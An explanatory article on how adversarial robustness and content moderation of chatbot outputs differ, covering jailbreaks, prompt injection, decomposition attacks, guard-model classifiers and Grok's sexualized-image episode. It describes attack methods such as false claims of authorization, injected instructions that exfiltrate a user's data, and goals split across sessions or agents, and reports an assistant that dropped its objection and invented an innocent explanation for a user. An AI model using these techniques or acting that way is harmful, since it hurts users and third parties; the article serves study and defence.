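# Adversarial robustness and content moderation of AI outputs: how they differ and how they work together

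## What do adversarial robustness and content moderation mean?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Content moderation means checking content against a written policy and acting on violations. It began with websites moderating what people posted, and AI companies now also moderate what large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write.

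Adversarial robustness and content moderation both help to keep a chatbot from producing things it should not, and one filter may serve both purposes. Someone who studies robustness wants to know the worst that an opponent can get out of a system. A moderator wants to know whether a particular text breaks a particular rule, and can usually decide without knowing who asked for the text or why. A single text is not enough to judge robustness, which depends on all the other inputs that an opponent could have tried.

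*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand attacks. It excludes failures that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) requires a defence to withstand the strongest possible attacker, who knows the defence, adapts to it and has plenty of computing power. Attacks on chatbots are usually jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something that its safeguards, the technical measures that prevent harmful output, should have blocked. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads turn it against its user's intent. Content moderation, by definition, requires a policy but not an adversary, and the same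 text can pass under one policy and fail under another.

### Two origins

The study of robustness took off with image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) took pictures that a neural network labelled correctly and computed a change to each one, almost too small to see, that made the network get it wrong. The paper named the results "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". Random changes do much less harm. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits in random noise until a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as strong brought its accuracy down to zero. People had fooled simpler classifiers before. Vassilev and colleagues trace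 attacks on spam filters back to 2004.

The kind of automated moderation now used on chatbots grew out of work on moderating online comments. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten crowd-workers judge each of about 116,000 comments against Wikipedia's rule "Do not make personal attacks anywhere in Wikipedia". They trained a classifier on the judgments and ran it over 63 million comments. In 2017 Jigsaw, the Google unit where two of the three worked, launched Perspective, a free public service that scored short texts for "toxicity". By 2023, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to help evaluate their models' output, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. Perspective's last day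 is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The difference between the two questions is easiest to see in symbols. Training an ordinary classifier, including one for moderation, means looking for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,\big].$$

$x$ is an input, such as a comment, and $y$ is its correct label, such as "attack" or "not an attack". $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the examples come from, which for a moderation system is its ordinary traffic. $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $L$ is the loss, which is larger when the classifier is more wrong about $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the traffic. The whole expression describes choosing the parameters that give the smallest average loss.

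Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

$\delta$ is a change the opponent makes to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The opponent sees each input $x$ and picks the allowed $\delta$ that most worsens the model's performance. The label $y$ stays the same, since an insult with a slightly altered spelling is still an insult.

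If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the average loss is the share of ordinary items that the classifier gets wrong, and the worst-case loss is the share that an opponent can make it get wrong. As long as $\mathcal{S}$ includes leaving the input unchanged, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss, and it can be far higher. A filter that misclassifies one comment in a hundred may also misclassify altered versions of the other ninety-nine, and testing on ordinary traffic would not reveal this. Training against the opponent helps, though how much depends on the task. Under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits but only 46% accurate on a standard set of small photographs.

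All of this relies on someone being able to write down $\mathcal{S}$ and $L$. For images that is fairly natural: no pixel may change by more than a small amount. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nothing comparable exists for chatbots. A harmful reply should never occur whatever the input was, so there is no original input for the attack to stay close to, and every possible text is allowed. "Harmful" has no formula either. Researchers fall back on a judge, either a person or another model, who reads the reply and decides. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, accordingly write the attacker's task as a search: find a prompt $P$, from all texts of any length, such that

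$$\text{Judge}(\text{LLM}(P),\,G)=1,$$

where $\text{LLM}(P)$ is the model's reply to the prompt and $G$ is the harmful goal. The judge returns 1 when the reply fulfils the goal and 0 otherwise. It is the same idea of a worst case as for images, but without the bounded set that made the image problem tractable.

### From a message to an action

A museum might run a visitor chatbot whose policy forbids insulting anyone or giving away the answers to the weekly quiz. When a visitor sends a message, an input classifier checks it for signs of a problem. If the classifier flags the message, the system sends a stock reply without passing the message to the model. Otherwise, the model writes an answer, which may be a refusal because developers train models to decline some requests. A second classifier then checks the answer. This can be an output classifier, which evaluates only the answer, or an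 exchange classifier, which evaluates it together with the visitor's message. An exchange classifier would help here because "1889" can't be recognized as a quiz answer without knowing that the visitor asked about question three. If the second classifier flags the answer, the system replaces it with a stock message; otherwise, the visitor receives it.

Xin and colleagues compress the sequence into

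$$\text{Filter}\big(\text{LLM}(\text{Filter}(P))\big),$$

to be read from the inside out. Each filter passes a safe text on unchanged, and blocks or replaces a harmful one. Deployed systems vary. Some have only one of the two checks, and some send doubtful items to a person. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, report that the New York Times planned to use Perspective in that way, as a first pass that flagged abusive comments for its moderators.

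In this chain, the two filters and whatever action follows a flag do the moderation. Robustness is a property of the whole chain and of each part separately. An attacker who defeats the model's training but trips the output filter gets nothing, so Xin and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both filters and the judge still finds the reply harmful.

### Four cases

An output can break the policy or comply with it whether or not anyone attacked the system, so there are four combinations. All four can occur with the museum's chatbot.

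| | Acceptable output | Violating output |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | A visitor asks when the museum opens, and the chatbot gives the hours. | A visitor asks for a pirate joke, and the reply calls the visitor a brainless barnacle. |
| **Adversarial input** | A web page that the chatbot reads contains a hidden instruction to end every answer with "banana". It does so. | A visitor disguises a request for a quiz answer, and the chatbot gives the answer away. |

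In the barnacle example, the request was innocent and the model overplayed the pirate role. The reply still breaks the rule against insults, so an output filter should catch it. A study of attacks would not count this failure, because nobody attacked the model.

The "banana" case is the reverse. The attack worked, so a stranger now controls part of what the chatbot tells its visitors. But the museum has no rule against that word, so a moderation filter that lets the reply through is working correctly. Researchers run tests like this. Nasr and colleagues, following the original evaluation of a defence against prompt injection, had their attacker try to make a model print a fixed, harmless phrase instead of doing its task. A failed attack also belongs in this cell of the table, because a polite refusal is acceptable text too. The output filter lets both the refusal and the hijacked answer through,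 although only the refusal counts as a success for robustness.

The rows of the table are harder to tell apart than the columns, because whether an input is adversarial depends on the purpose of the person who chose it, and a filter has only the text. For example, someone trying to cheat and a curious child may type the same plain request for the answer to question three.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

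A moderation classifier usually returns a score between 0 and 1. The score's meaning depends on how the classifier was trained, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the text is worse. Wulczyn and colleagues trained some of their models on the share of readers who considered each comment an attack. For those models, a score of 0.7 predicts that seven in ten readers would call the comment an attack. They trained other models on the majority's verdict, so a score of 0.7 from those means a 70% chance that most readers would call it an attack. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores corresponded neither to how severe a text was nor to how common such texts are.

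The operator turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and flagging every item that scores at or above it. A false positive is an acceptable item that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable items it flags. A false negative is a violating item that the classifier misses, and recall is the share of violating items it catches. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false positive rate, but it never reduces either. Over-blocking occurs when false positives lead the system to refuse requests or block replies that the policy allows.

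Rates can mislead when violations are rare. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, Wulczyn and colleagues found that about 1% were personal attacks. If a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% screened 10,000 comments, 100 of them attacks, it would catch 90 attacks and miss 10. It would also flag 99 of the 9,900 harmless comments, so more than half of the comments it flagged would be harmless.

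An experiment from the year Perspective launched shows both errors and how an attacker can cause one of them. Hosseini and colleagues took nine abusive sentences from Perspective's website, which it scored between 79% and 91% toxic. When they slightly changed how the abusive words were written, leaving the meaning plain to any reader, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. When they instead negated the sentences, so that a person was now "not" stupid, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. With an illustrative threshold of 50%, recall is nine out of nine on the original sentences and zero out of nine on the altered ones, and the classifier wrongly flags all nine negated ones. Nine hand-picked sentences reveal little about error rates on real traffic, but they show that recall measured on ordinary comments may not hold when somebody is trying to get past the filter. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026)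 found that Perspective had not significantly improved since that experiment.

The main measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that yield the forbidden result. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that studies mostly report the share of *goals* that the attacker reached, and may allow one attempt per goal or several hundred. Even if a single attempt works only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts works is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They found a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts at each goal and the other had one.

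The number also inherits the errors of the judge who decides what counts as success, since the judge is itself a classifier. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, then on average a study that allows one attempt per goal will report

$$\text{recall}\times\alpha \;+\; \text{false positive rate}\times(1-\alpha),$$

with both rates being the judge's. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two systems that are equally easy to attack, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge's errors lean towards false alarms on one system and towards misses on the other, the reported rates come out at 60% and 46%.

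## Which threats does each one address?

A chatbot can do harm without anyone intending it, or because someone has worked hard to make it do so. The cases differ in who acts, what that person needs, and whether a filter could detect the harm from the output.

| What happens | Who acts, and what they need | Who suffers | Does the harm show in the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model produces abuse unprompted | Nobody; the user sent an ordinary message | The user, or people the text insults | Usually |
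| A user plainly asks for forbidden content | Someone with an account and no special knowledge | Often a person outside the conversation | Often, though a lack of consent may not |
| A user jailbreaks the model | Someone who knows or guesses what the safeguards let through, and can try again | Often a person outside the conversation | Often, though a false excuse may hide it |
| A third party injects instructions | Someone who can put text where the model will read it | The user or the operator | Often not |
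| A user collects harmless answers and combines them | Someone who can split a goal into parts | Often a person outside the conversation | Not in any single answer |

### Abuse that nobody asked for

The museum chatbot's barnacle insult belongs here because the user knows nothing special about the system, wants nothing forbidden, and may be the one who gets hurt. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) mentions press reports of toxic and antisemitic output from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The headline of one, a July 2025 NPR story, was about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". That case belongs here only if users had not goaded the chatbot into it.

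No attacker is looking for these failures, so they occur in ordinary traffic, and average loss is a reasonable measure of them. Only an output filter is much use against them, because nothing was wrong with the input.

### Plain requests: Grok in early 2026

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs and asking Grok to undress the person shown or put them in a bikini, and Grok posted the results in the same threads. As Fontana and colleagues point out, making and sharing such a picture used to require a separate tool, a copy of the photograph and somewhere to publish the result. On X, users could do it with one reply and without knowing how Grok worked.

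Most of the people pictured had not requested the images themselves. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Nearly all were replies, and 97.5% of the replies came from someone other than the original poster.

Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, against 311,762 in the nine days before. It estimates that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, used a random sample of 20,000 images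 to estimate that 65% of Grok's images, or just over three million, were sexualized. Its count included men and children, and pictures of people in swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children. Neither estimate measures how many of the people shown had consented.

The jump is a problem for a moderation system even without an attacker. If millions of people discover a new use for the product between December and January, a filter's error rate on December's traffic is a poor predictor of its error rate on January's.

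Outsiders can only infer what filters xAI had from what got through. Bouchaud found requests in which users said exactly what they wanted, including one to replace a Nazi flag with an Islamic State one, and took them as evidence of "insufficient input filtering". That seems right, since even a crude word list would have caught the flag request.

Musk gave a different account in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it*. He wrote that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" may sometimes do "something unexpected". He was responding to reports of naked images of minors in particular. Hacking doesn't explain the whole flood, because people asked for the pictures in plain words and Grok made them. Musk promised to fix any such bug immediately, and a company can patch a trick, but blocking plain requests takes a rule against the content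 and a filter that enforces it.

The company then changed its rules. On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. On January 14, it announced that it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also blocked users from generating such images of real people on the platform in countries where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues report that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

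The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the new arrangements with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person. In a second round in late January, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters could not say whether the drop came from a change at xAI or from chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts every time, so existing models were capable of refusing them. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, and their prompts were not a sample of what real users type.

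Fontana and colleagues gathered about two million public Grok conversations from February 19 to March 27, 2026, and examined the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 as explicit requests for intimate images of a real person that Grok had fulfilled. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of those, or 3.05% of the image conversations. More than 40% of the flags were false positives, which is common when violations are rare. Most of the users appeared only once, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases.

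The January share of about half and the March share of 3% are not comparable, because the January figures counted every sexualized picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only confirmed requests for one. They had no sample from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank. They also left out conversations that produced no image, so their figure does not measure how often Grok refused. It does show that the restrictions did not end the practice, even on the public account they covered.

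Missing consent is hard for any filter to detect, because a picture of a woman in a bikini looks the same whether or not she asked for it. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and Fontana and colleagues had no way of checking. An output filter that checks only the finished image has even less information. An exchange classifier could at least use the wording of the request, and in the Reuters tests the testers often wrote outright that the person did not consent.

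The UK regulator Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on January 12. The investigation was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. An EU ban on apps that undress people in pictures began to apply in December.

### Jailbreaks

Some people give up after one refusal, and others rephrase. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of 43 incidents with Grok in which users had used substitute terms to get past the safeguards. They still wanted the same picture, but now they were working against a defence, so they would count in a study of robustness.

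A clearer case involving the same product came in July 2026, when the security company Mindgard showed that Grok would make nude and gory images from a prompt that never asked for them, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). A filter that checks prompts for forbidden requests would find none in this one, but a filter that checks images could still catch the results. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok refused repeatedly, and Mindgard replied that further attempts can eventually work. Each refusal gives a jailbreaker a hint about what to change. A jailbreaker needs only an ordinary user's access, and persistence and some idea of what the safeguards respond to may be enough.

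### What real attackers typed

Researchers invent most of the jailbreaks in the literature. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group Talos, instead examines what criminals typed. It draws on prompt logs, instruction files and other traces that AI tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, had left on attackers' machines.

Talos found that most of the time the user claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. It found no elaborate encoding or sophisticated tricks. Some users said they owned the equipment they were attacking. Others said the job was a hacking competition or part of a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One fraudster stored the claim in the assistant's long-term memory, so it carried over into every later session.

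Falsely claiming to be a hired tester meets the definition of a jailbreak, but it takes no more skill than a plain request, and a real tester could truthfully type the same sentence. Talos also found the files of someone who seemed to be a legitimate researcher, including a list of systems that a real bug bounty permitted them to test. The model helped, apparently rightly. Neither the prompt nor the code that the model writes can establish who owns a server. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the models are "in a tough spot" because security professionals need this kind of help.

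An AI assistant can drop a safety objection because of a claim it hasn't verified. In one exchange, a man running a bulk-mail operation asked an assistant whether it was legal. The assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages came close to phishing. When he replied that the recipients were his own former users, the assistant dropped its objection entirely and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. Talos judged the man's claim doubtful based on the website's public history, which the assistant had not checked.

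The models sometimes refused. One repeatedly objected to helping an attacker build a tool to knock servers offline, but only after it had delivered the basic version. In another operation, a model asked for written permission before it would run an exploit against a live website, and it declined to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions with the same person, however, a short claim of ownership was enough to start password attacks. A third attacker argued at length with a model that refused, then switched to one without safeguards, which did the work, so no improvement to the first model's robustness would have stopped that attacker.

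The most careful attackers are probably missing from the logs, because Talos found only logs that their owners had exposed online by mistake, as Biasini told Axios. The logs do cover some very capable operators. One group had automated its break-ins from first search to lasting access. Simple methods were enough even for people this skilled.

An attacker who gets what they want with one false sentence has no reason to use a better technique, so we can't tell from the logs what the same people would do against stricter safeguards. The logs are also incomplete. For one operation that harvested passwords and keys, Cisco Talos had the instruction files and the resulting tools but no conversations. The report describes cases but doesn't count requests, so it gives no success rate to compare with laboratory results.

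A company that runs a model can see its users' prompts even when those users are careful with their own machines. Google Cloud reported that UNC2814, a hacking group it tracks, had told Gemini to act as a security expert, which is again a simple pretence. But Google can only report on the groups it notices. The logs behind Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) came from the attackers' own infrastructure, like many of Talos's, and may also over-represent careless attackers. These attackers put in more effort, though, repeatedly reworking their prompts in a campaign that took about 150 gigabytes of data from targets linked to the Mexican government. So some real attackers do revise their approach, and a test that uses only fixed prompts would miss them.

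### Instructions from a third party

In a prompt injection, the user is a victim or a bystander. The attacker needs no account and may never see a reply. The attacker only needs to write something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and guess roughly what the model can do for its user.

Suppose the museum's chatbot can now handle school visits. A teacher books one and asks about nearby hotels. The chatbot reads a hotel's web page, where somebody has hidden an instruction to send a copy of the booking to an outside address. It answers the teacher's question correctly, but it also sends that address a courteous email with the teacher's name, phone number and the date of the visit.

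The text of that email complies with the museum's policy, which forbids insults and quiz answers. Adding a rule against personal data would not solve the problem, because a filter enforcing it would flag every genuine booking confirmation along with the stolen copy, which has the same text. Only the recipient is wrong, so to detect the theft a system must check who is entitled to the data and whether the instruction came from the teacher or from the hotel's page. Defences against prompt injection therefore tend to focus on where an instruction came from and what the model may do with it.

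A model with tools can disclose private information through a tool call rather than a message. A tool call is a structured command to other software, such as a search or a calendar entry. If a search includes the teacher's phone number, whoever runs the search engine receives it. A filter trained on abusive comments is unlikely to flag the number because it is only a string of digits.

Moderation still catches injections that make the chatbot produce forbidden content. If the hidden instruction had told the chatbot to insult the teacher, the output filter should have blocked the reply like any other insult. But an attacker who wants data or money doesn't need it to produce forbidden content.

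### Harm in pieces

A single user can also get around a filter by asking for pieces of the forbidden information and combining them. The museum's chatbot is not allowed to reveal that the answer to question three, the year a whale skeleton arrived, is 1889. A visitor asks when the museum opened, and the chatbot says 1871. The next day the visitor asks how long after the opening the whale came, and the chatbot says 18 years. Neither reply contains the answer, but the visitor adds the two numbers to get it.

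*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives the distinction a formal shape. A conversation contains direct harm if a single message fulfils a harmful aim by itself. In the other case a monitor has to look for a set of messages $I$, out of the $t$ messages so far, such that

$$\bigcup_{i\in I} c_i \models h, \qquad h\in\mathcal{H}.$$

Here $c_i$ is what message $i$ contributes, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harmful aims, and $\models$ means that the contributions together fulfil the aim $h$. In the whale example, $I$ contains the two questions with their replies, and neither would satisfy the condition alone.

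This is harder than judging one text, partly because nobody can list $\mathcal{H}$ in advance, so the monitor has to recognize an aim that hasn't been described to it. The relevant messages may also be far apart. In the benchmark's harder version, every second request is harmless and unrelated to the goal. A monitor could catch everything by raising the alarm at the first message, so the benchmark rewards only alarms within a set window.

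A user can also split a goal over separate sessions and reassemble the pieces outside the model. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) studies this method, and its experiments suggest that more capable models can make it easier. The experiments cannot show how often people do it, because measuring that would require private usage logs.

Files recovered by Talos show that at least one group split its break-ins into harmless-looking tasks. Its toolkit, Hephaestus, divided each break-in among more than a dozen AI agents, giving each a narrow task in neutral wording and none the whole objective. Talos found successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that any model had refused. A filter that checked each request separately could have judged every one correctly and still allowed the entire operation.

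The Grok conversations contain a milder version. Three quarters of those confirmed by Fontana and colleagues combined two or more kinds of change, such as a new outfit and a different pose, and many of the changes would look innocent by themselves. But the finished picture contains all the changes, so a filter can examine them together. In the whale example, the full arrival date appears only on the visitor's notepad. A monitor that kept both conversations could still connect them if the visitor used the same account. If the visitor asked the museum's chatbot one question and a different company's chatbot the other, neither operator would have both conversations.

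## How does a moderation classifier judge a model's output?

Before software can enforce the museum's policy against insults and quiz answers, someone has to decide what counts as an insult, collect examples, train or configure a classifier, set a threshold, and choose what to do with replies that cross it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service for developers.

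### From policy to decision

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines moderation as a function of a text $x$ under a policy $p$:

$$f_p(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful under } p,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A policy usually becomes a list of harm categories, called a taxonomy. OpenAI's had five: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some categories were divided into levels. The worst level of hateful content covered threats and calls for violence against a group, while derogatory stereotypes were a milder violation. Neutral mentions of a group and hate speech quoted for comment were acceptable. Markov and colleagues say that the finer levels reduced disagreement among annotators, the people who label examples.

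Vague instructions force annotators to rely on their own judgment, so the classifier learns from inconsistent labels. OpenAI held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. It also audited the labels by checking, for each category, ten texts that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the current classifier scored above 50%. Counting how often auditors and annotators agreed across all texts would have been useless, because an annotator who marked everything harmless would be right nearly all the time.

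Violations are hard to find. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so 2,000 random prompts would on average contain fewer than one. OpenAI therefore used its latest classifier to search the traffic for texts worth labelling. It picked some texts with high scores, some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain, and some at random. About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained a violation, compared with 3.4% of those chosen purely at random. For the rarest categories, OpenAI used its language model GPT-3 to write examples.

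OpenAI built the classifier by replacing the last layer of a small GPT model with eight small networks, each of which scores one category. Five cover the main categories and three cover the most severe content: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence. The classifier learns the rules only from labelled examples, not from the written policy, so it can also learn accidental patterns in the data. An early version gave the phrase "black women" a high hate score. To counter this, OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples. Some made the same unflattering remark about a group of people and about an object, to teach the classifier that neither the group's name nor the remark is hateful by itself.

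Instead of a single threshold, the operator sets a threshold $\tau_c$ for each category $c$, and the system flags a text if

$$s_c(x)\ge\tau_c\quad\text{for at least one } c,$$

where $s_c(x)$ is the text's score in that category. With separate thresholds, an operator can be strict about threats and relaxed about rudeness, so that the barnacle reply passes with a score of 0.62 for harassment while a threat that scores 0.62 for violence does not.

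When the classifier flags a reply, the system can withhold it, replace it with a stock message, show it with a warning, or deliver it and log the case. It can also send the reply to a person for review, but a visitor asking about opening hours won't wait for a moderator, so human review of a live chat mostly happens afterwards. The museum might replace replies that score above 0.9 and log those between 0.5 and 0.9 for staff to read later.

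### Scorers with fixed categories

OpenAI's 2022 classifier has its policy built in. Later designs move some or all of the policy into the classifier's input, where an operator can edit it.

| Design | Where the policy is | What the classifier returns | How an operator changes a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-category scorer, such as Perspective | In the training labels | A score for each category | Relabel examples and retrain |
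| Guard model, such as Llama Guard | In the training labels and in a list of categories in the prompt | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the categories violated | Edit the list, or retrain for a bigger change |
| Reasoning model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard | In a document that accompanies each text | A decision and the reasoning behind it | Edit the document |

Perspective's main score measures "toxicity", which covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. That target made sense for a newspaper's comment section, but it is too narrow for a chatbot, which can give dangerous advice politely. Perspective also has no category for self-harm.

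Perspective is in its last month of operation. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

When Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, each scored higher on data labelled under its own definitions. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier's scores separate violations from other texts and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For hateful content in OpenAI's own test set, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. On Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's classifier 0.93, although OpenAI's taxonomy had no exact equivalent of "toxic" and Markov and colleagues had to approximate one.

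### Guard models

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to classify conversations. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue that existing moderation services suited chatbots badly, partly because they enforced fixed policies and did not treat a user's request and an AI's answer as separate problems.

Each request to Llama Guard contains a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the reply, the conversation, and the required output format. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds the codes of the violated categories. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as a score on which an operator can set a threshold.

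Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on three quarters of Meta's dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies. To train the model to judge only by the categories in its prompt, they sometimes deleted the categories that an example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". On OpenAI's 2022 test set, Llama Guard's area under the curve was 0.84 with its own categories and 0.87 with OpenAI's categories and a few examples in the prompt, compared with 0.86 for OpenAI's own classifier. A guard model can thus follow a somewhat different policy when its prompt is changed, without new training.

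Llama Guard 4 (2025) has 12 billion parameters and accepts both text and images, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists the current taxonomy's 14 categories, which come from the industry consortium MLCommons and range from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse. Other developers have used far more training data than Meta did in 2023. *TRACE* (2026) lists about 87,000 examples for WildGuard (2024), 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard (2026). YuFeng-XGuard also explains its verdicts and accepts custom categories.

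### One reply under two policies

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves, and it replies: "I'm so sorry. That sounds very painful, and I'm glad you told me." The reply is kind, but it does not tell the user where to get help.

OpenAI's 2022 self-harm policy covered graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for it. The reply contains neither, so the correct label is 0 and the user should receive the reply. Under Llama Guard's original policy, when someone expressed an intent to harm themselves, any reply that did not link to appropriate health resources was a violation, "even if entirely supportive". By that rule, the correct label is 1, and the system might replace the reply with one that links to a helpline.

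Better training would not bring the two classifiers into agreement, because each label is right under its own policy. The policies also require different information. A classifier can apply OpenAI's policy to the reply alone, but it needs the user's message as well to apply Llama Guard's, since the same reply would be fine if the user had a toothache. The real Llama Guard might not get this case right, because only 96 replies in its dataset were in the self-harm category.

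Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for texts that one policy would allow and another would forbid. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model's developers trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that one was stricter than the other, and gave the label to texts on which the two disagreed. An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

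The choice of mode greatly affects the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are real violations. On prompts from Aegis, a benchmark with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive 2022 set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The model's advertised average over seven English prompt benchmarks is 90.0, ahead of 87.0 for its nearest rival, PolyGuard. But that average uses the better mode for each benchmark, and using either mode throughout would give an average of about 86. An operator can also choose the mode that suits its policy, but first has to find out which one that is.

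Even when its policy fits, a guard model can rank texts in the right order but have its threshold in the wrong place. In the comparisons in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but its overall F1 was 82.75, below WildGuard's 84.83 and the 84.91 of LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model. Operators should therefore choose the threshold using labelled examples from their own traffic.

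### Models that read the policy

None of these taxonomies has a category for quiz answers, and the museum doesn't have thousands of examples to train a classifier on. It could instead write down its rule and give it to a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in text before answering. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models for moderation, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts.

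The model takes a policy and a text, and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing the policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and a few short examples of both violating and acceptable text. The museum's policy could list this week's quiz questions, give "the whale arrived in 1889" as a violation and "the whale is in the east hall" as acceptable, and tell the model to refer unclear cases to staff. The guide advises against words such as "usually" and gives 400 to 600 tokens as the best policy length, although the model can handle about 10,000. When the quiz changes, the museum edits the policy and doesn't need to retrain the model.

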